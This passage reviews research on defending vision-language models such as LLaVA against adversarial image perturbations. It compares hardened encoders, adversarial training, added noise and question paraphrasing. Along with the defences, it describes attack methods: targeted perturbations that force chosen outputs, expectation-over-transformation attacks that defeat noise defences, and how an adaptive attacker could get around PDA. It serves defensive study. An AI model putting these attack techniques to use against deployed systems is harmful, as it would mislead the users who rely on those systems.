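Schlarmann and colleagues, who developed FARE, see two problems with TeCoA. First, training on a fixed list of classes can distort features that those classes don't need. For example, the label "minibus" doesn't specify a colour, so TeCoA does little to make the encoder preserve colour, which a VQA question might ask about. Second, TeCoA's loss uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the feature vector. The loss treats (3, 1) and (6, 2) as equivalent, but an LVLM's alignment module would receive numbers twice as large from the second vector.

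Both methods used ten PGD steps and two passes through ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of CLIP's original training computation. Schlarmann and colleagues then put the encoders into the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The number after each method's name is the perturbation budget used in training.

| Encoder | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 2/255 | TextVQA, 4/255 |
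|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 37.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 | 24.1 | 12.1 | 8.8 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 | 31.9 | 14.7 | 9.1 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 | 20.7 | 12.6 | 9.3 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 | 27.6 | 15.8 | 10.9 |

FARE's main advantage is accuracy on clean images. On attacked VQAv2 questions, it is no better than TeCoA at the larger training budget, and the differences are well within the margin of error for 500 samples. Results for OpenFlamingo were similar. At 2/255, all four hardened encoders raised the model's VQAv2 score from 1.8 to about 24.

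LLaVA's scores under attack are still low with all of these encoders. UNITER-Base scored higher, 45.81 on VQAv2, without seeing any images. This comparison is rough because the models and test samples differ, but it suggests that attacking an image often lowers accuracy more than removing it does.

Whether hardening raises the average score depends on how common attacks are. The FARE encoder trained at 4/255 loses 6.2 points on clean VQAv2 questions and gains 30.5 on questions attacked at that budget. The average therefore rises only if attackers perturb more than about 17% of the images. A developer may still prefer the hardened encoder, because a few answers chosen by an attacker can matter more than many ordinary mistakes.

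Hardening is more effective against attackers who want a specific output. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA write six chosen sentences, using 25 images per sentence and 10,000 attack steps. The attack succeeded every time with ordinary CLIP but never with the two encoders trained at 4/255, even when the attack budget was also 4/255.

Robust encoders also lowered LLaVA's score on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are in a picture. The score, which reflects both missed and invented objects, was 84.5 with CLIP, 76.3 with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, and 72.2 with the corresponding TeCoA encoder.

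### Attackers who use the hardened encoder

For the attacked scores in the table, Schlarmann and colleagues gave the attacker full access to LLaVA with the hardened encoder. An attacker who doesn't know about the replacement does much less damage. In a captioning test at 4/255, adversarial images computed on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP lowered that model's CIDEr score to 3.1. LLaVA with FARE scored 105.3 on the same images and 40.9 when attacked directly.

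Testing only the old images would therefore have made the defence look almost perfect. Even a direct attack can miss the worst perturbations, as Mei and colleagues showed when they tested FARE.

### Whether staying close to CLIP limits robustness

FARE works with existing LVLMs because its encoder is trained to reproduce CLIP's features. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that this constraint limits how robust an encoder can become. They took encoders without it and trained LLaVA to work with them. LLaVA's training usually has two stages, which first train the alignment module on image-text pairs and then tune that module and the language model to follow instructions.

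Their main encoder, AdvXLCLIP-L, is the same size as CLIP ViT-L/14 but was adversarially trained on image-text pairs from the web. AdvXL-G had further adversarial training on ImageNet, while a smaller encoder, ViT-B/16, was adversarially trained only on ImageNet. For comparison, the researchers retrained FARE and Sim-CLIP, which both stay close to CLIP's features, for images of 336 by 336 pixels.

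| Encoder | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | VQAv2, 8/255, stronger attack | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 8/255, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 75.46 | 28.40 | 0 | 42.86 | 0 |
| FARE | 67.10 | 40.94 | 19.12 | 31.00 | 5.66 |
| Sim-CLIP | 65.08 | 40.70 | 21.76 | 24.86 | 4.74 |
| ViT-B/16 | 57.90 | 38.56 | 13.18 | 9.80 | 1.20 |
| AdvXL-G | 67.50 | 50.98 | 32.36 | 22.64 | 9.42 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 72.38 | 57.82 | 37.60 | 38.98 | 16.44 |

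AdvXLCLIP-L is clearly better than FARE both with and without an attack. On VQAv2, its clean accuracy is only 3.1 points below CLIP's. Using AdvXLCLIP-L instead of CLIP would raise the average score if attackers perturbed at least about 8% of the images with the stronger attack at 8/255.

Measured robustness also depends on the strength of the attack. At 4/255, Malik and colleagues ran APGD once against a single correct answer. A stronger attack follows the multi-stage method of Schlarmann and colleagues. At 8/255, LLaVA with ordinary CLIP still scored 26.34 on VQAv2 under the simpler attack. Its score fell to 0 under the stronger one, which shows that the undefended model has no real robustness.

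The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staying close to CLIP. AdvXLCLIP-L lacks that constraint, but it was also trained on far more adversarial examples than FARE, which had two passes through ImageNet. ViT-B/16 also lacks the constraint, yet it was less robust than FARE under the stronger attack. That result is inconclusive because ViT-B/16 is a smaller model, but more varied training data is at least as plausible an explanation as the missing constraint. Malik and colleagues conclude that large-scale adversarial training on images with text is the critical factor. Training an encoder with FARE's loss on the same web data would separate the two effects.

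Robust encoders may still need to carry much of the same information as CLIP, even if they represent it differently. To choose encoders before training a whole LVLM, Malik and colleagues learned a single matrix for each encoder that maps its features to CLIP's, and then tested how well the mapped features classified images under attack. The encoders that did well on this test, including AdvXL-G, also did well in LLaVA. Their adversarial pre-training had used CLIP's frozen text encoder, so they probably learned similar distinctions to CLIP's even though their features are not identical.

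### Adversarial training of the whole LVLM

Malik and colleagues also trained LLaVA's language model and alignment module on perturbed images, using three PGD steps with a budget of 4/255. With AdvXLCLIP-L as a frozen encoder, this raised the average score on four VQA datasets from 25.9 to 30.2 under the stronger attack at 8/255. The average score on clean images fell from 51.9 to 49.4. Training with one PGD step instead of three lowered the score under attack to 27.3, and five steps did no better than three.

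The same training failed with ordinary CLIP. LLaVA's average clean VQA score fell from 54.5 to 36.5, and the stronger attack still reduced its accuracy to almost zero. On clean VQAv2 questions it scored 48.96, only slightly more than UNITER-Base achieved without images, so the training had removed most of the benefit of the image. A small perturbation can change ordinary CLIP's features so much that the later layers have little reliable information to learn from.

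Training the robust encoder together with the rest of LLaVA also made the model less robust than keeping the encoder frozen. The average captioning score under the stronger attack was 35.1 with joint training and 43.5 with the frozen encoder. Three PGD steps on the instruction data probably weren't enough to maintain the robustness the encoder had gained from much larger pre-training.

The AdvXL encoders are public, so a developer doesn't have to repeat their pre-training, which takes a lot of compute. But because these encoders can't simply replace CLIP in an existing LVLM, the developer has to train the alignment module and tune the language model. Adversarial training in the second stage would take roughly four times as long as ordinary training.

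### Adding captions to FARE

*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* keeps FARE's constraint but adds captions to the training. Its method, DAFT, combines FARE's distance between features with a loss that compares the perturbed image $z$ with two captions:

$$L_{\text{sem}}=\max\bigl(\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t^-))-\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t^+))+a,\ 0\bigr).$$

Here $t^+$ is the image's own caption and $t^-$ is the most similar of the other captions in the training batch. With the margin $a$ at its default of 0.2, the loss reaches zero only when the similarity to $t^+$ is at least 0.2 higher than the similarity to $t^-$. Suppose a perturbed picture of a red bus has a similarity of 0.30 to "a red bus at a stop" and 0.25 to "a blue bus in traffic". The loss is 0.25 − 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.15, so training continues to separate the two. Training on such captions, unlike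 training on class names, favours encodings that preserve the colour.

The researchers trained DAFT, FARE and TeCoA on the same captioned photographs from COCO, with a budget of 4/255, and tested the encoders in LLaVA-1.5.

| Encoder | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 | Four VQA datasets, clean | Four datasets, 2/255 | Four datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.7 | 7.7 | 1.5 | 55.3 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
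| TeCoA | 61.4 | 38.3 | 30.7 | 43.0 | 26.1 | 21.3 |
| FARE | 67.6 | 40.2 | 33.0 | 48.1 | 29.0 | 23.6 |
| DAFT | 66.7 | 41.4 | 34.5 | 47.5 | 30.1 | 24.5 |

DAFT's average score under attack is about one point higher than FARE's, but its clean score is 0.6 points lower. Each dataset contributed 1,000 attacked samples, so the margin of error for a single VQAv2 score is about three points. On TextVQA at 4/255, DAFT scored lower than FARE (8.7 against 9.4).

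DAFT's additional loss adds almost no training time. The reported time per training step is 162 seconds for DAFT, 159 for FARE and 166 for TeCoA. Creating the captions could take more effort, since DAFT needs accurate descriptions of its images, while FARE can use any images.

FARE's part of the loss accounts for most of the robustness. The average VQA score at 2/255 was 29.0 without the captions, the same as FARE's, and 24.2 with only the captions. Combining them improved the score only slightly, which is consistent with Malik and colleagues' view that methods tied to CLIP's features soon reach a limit, although DAFT also used a much smaller dataset than AdvXLCLIP-L.

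When the researchers compared each image with the least similar caption instead of the most similar, the average VQA score at 2/255 fell to 3.4. They point out that the caption loss would then quickly reach zero and teach the encoder very little. The low score is still difficult to explain, because FARE's part of the training should have produced a score near 29 if the test included it.

The attacker appears to have had access to the new encoders in these tests, because FARE's score fell from 67.6 to 33.0 under attack. One caption in the paper could mean that the researchers attacked the original LLaVA and replaced its encoder afterwards, but FARE would then have kept almost all of its clean score, as in the earlier captioning test by Schlarmann and colleagues.

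### Adding random noise to each image

A developer who can't retrain the encoder can change each image before the model processes it. Malik and colleagues added uniform or Gaussian noise to the images given to LLaVA with ordinary CLIP. An attacker optimises the perturbation for one exact pattern of colour values, so random changes to those values can disrupt it. Moderate noise usually leaves the meaning of a clean image intact.

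The encoder's features support this explanation. The average cosine similarity between the features of attacked and clean images was 0.53 without added noise and rose to 0.71 as the noise increased. With the adversarially trained LLaVA, the similarity was about 0.95 even without noise, and adding noise made little difference.

Malik and colleagues call this a black-box defence, although the attacker has the model's weights and gradients and lacks only knowledge of the noise. They also tested an attacker who expects noise and optimises the average loss over several random samples $n_i$:

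$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}L\bigl(f(x'+n_i,t),y\bigr).$$

This technique, expectation over transformation (EOT), favours perturbations that work for most noise patterns instead of just one, but each attack step takes about $m$ times as much computation. Even against this attack, adding noise raised LLaVA's scores from near zero to levels comparable with those of hardened encoders, with little loss on clean images.

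Noise is still not a dependable defence, since Malik and colleagues state that these gains do not extend to attackers who know everything about the system and adapt fully to the defence. For example, if the system always used the same noise pattern, an attacker who knew it could account for it when computing the attack. Testing with too few noise samples or too few attack steps can also make the defence look stronger than it is.

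Adding fresh noise to every submission has a different weakness, since the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. If each independent attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 89%. This weakness matters less when the attacker publishes an image and an honest user submits it once.

The added computation is negligible, because the model still answers only once. Changing the prompt adds equally little computation, but it helped much less. Malik and colleagues tried warning the model about possible perturbations and adding random words or sentences. Under the stronger attack, these changes helped only marginally with ordinary CLIP, though they gave some further protection to models that were already robust.

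### Asking the question in several ways

Xu, Luo and Liu (2026), in *PDA*, use the question more extensively. Their defence, Paraphrase-Decomposition-Aggregation, works with any LVLM that returns text, including commercial ones. It has three steps:

1. A text-only language model rewrites the question in several ways. "What colour is the bus?" might become "Which colour is the bus painted?"
2. It divides each version into simple questions about the picture, such as "Is there a bus?", "Is the bus red?" and "Is the bus blue?"
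3. The LVLM answers these questions, and the system combines the answers, first for each version and then across all versions. It uses voting when there is a fixed set of answers and a language model when the answer is free text.

The language model doesn't see the image while it rewrites and divides the question, so the perturbation can't influence those steps. But a poor division can still do harm. If the simple questions mention only red and blue, for instance, their answers may not provide enough information to recognise a green bus.

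Xu and colleagues also describe three versions that use less computation because they query the LVLM only once for each rewritten question. PDA-RJV uses a language model to judge each answer before a weighted vote, PDA-RDA combines the answers with one language-model call, and PDA-PV combines them without a language model. The table gives the results of their formulas for five rewritten questions with four simple questions each.

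| Method | LVLM calls | Language-model calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| PDA-PV | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| PDA-RDA | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| PDA-RJV | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Full PDA | 20 | 27 | 47 |

Running some calls in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation. Xu and colleagues report that PDA consistently improves robustness across VQA, classification and captioning, with small losses on clean inputs, and that the versions that use less computation keep most of the benefit.

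Voting helps only if the attack fails on most versions of the question. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of answering each of five versions correctly, independently of the others, and gives the same wrong answer whenever it fails. A majority vote would then be correct 84% of the time. If the chance were 30%, the vote would be correct only 16% of the time, which is worse than asking once. In practice the errors aren't independent, because every version is asked about the same perturbed image.

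PDA's benefit should therefore depend on the attack. Mei and colleagues showed that a perturbation aimed at one set of questions can lose much of its effect on others. Rewritten questions are more closely related to the original, so PDA may help less than that result suggests. VEAttack and QAVA would be a harder test because they damage features that many questions depend on.

In the threat model that Xu and colleagues define, the attacker has all the LVLM's weights, but the attack objective contains only the original question. An attacker who knows about PDA could generate similar versions $t_1,\dots,t_n$ with another language model and maximise the average loss over them:

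$$\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\bigl(f(x',t_i),y\bigr).$$

This is the same idea as EOT, with rewritten questions in place of noise. The attacker wouldn't need to know the exact wording that PDA will use, only wording similar enough for the perturbation to carry over. Researchers could test this by computing the perturbation on one set of rewritten questions and running PDA with a new set. They could also include the simple questions in the attack, since an attacker who makes the model answer "no" to "Is the bus red?" affects every version that contains that question.
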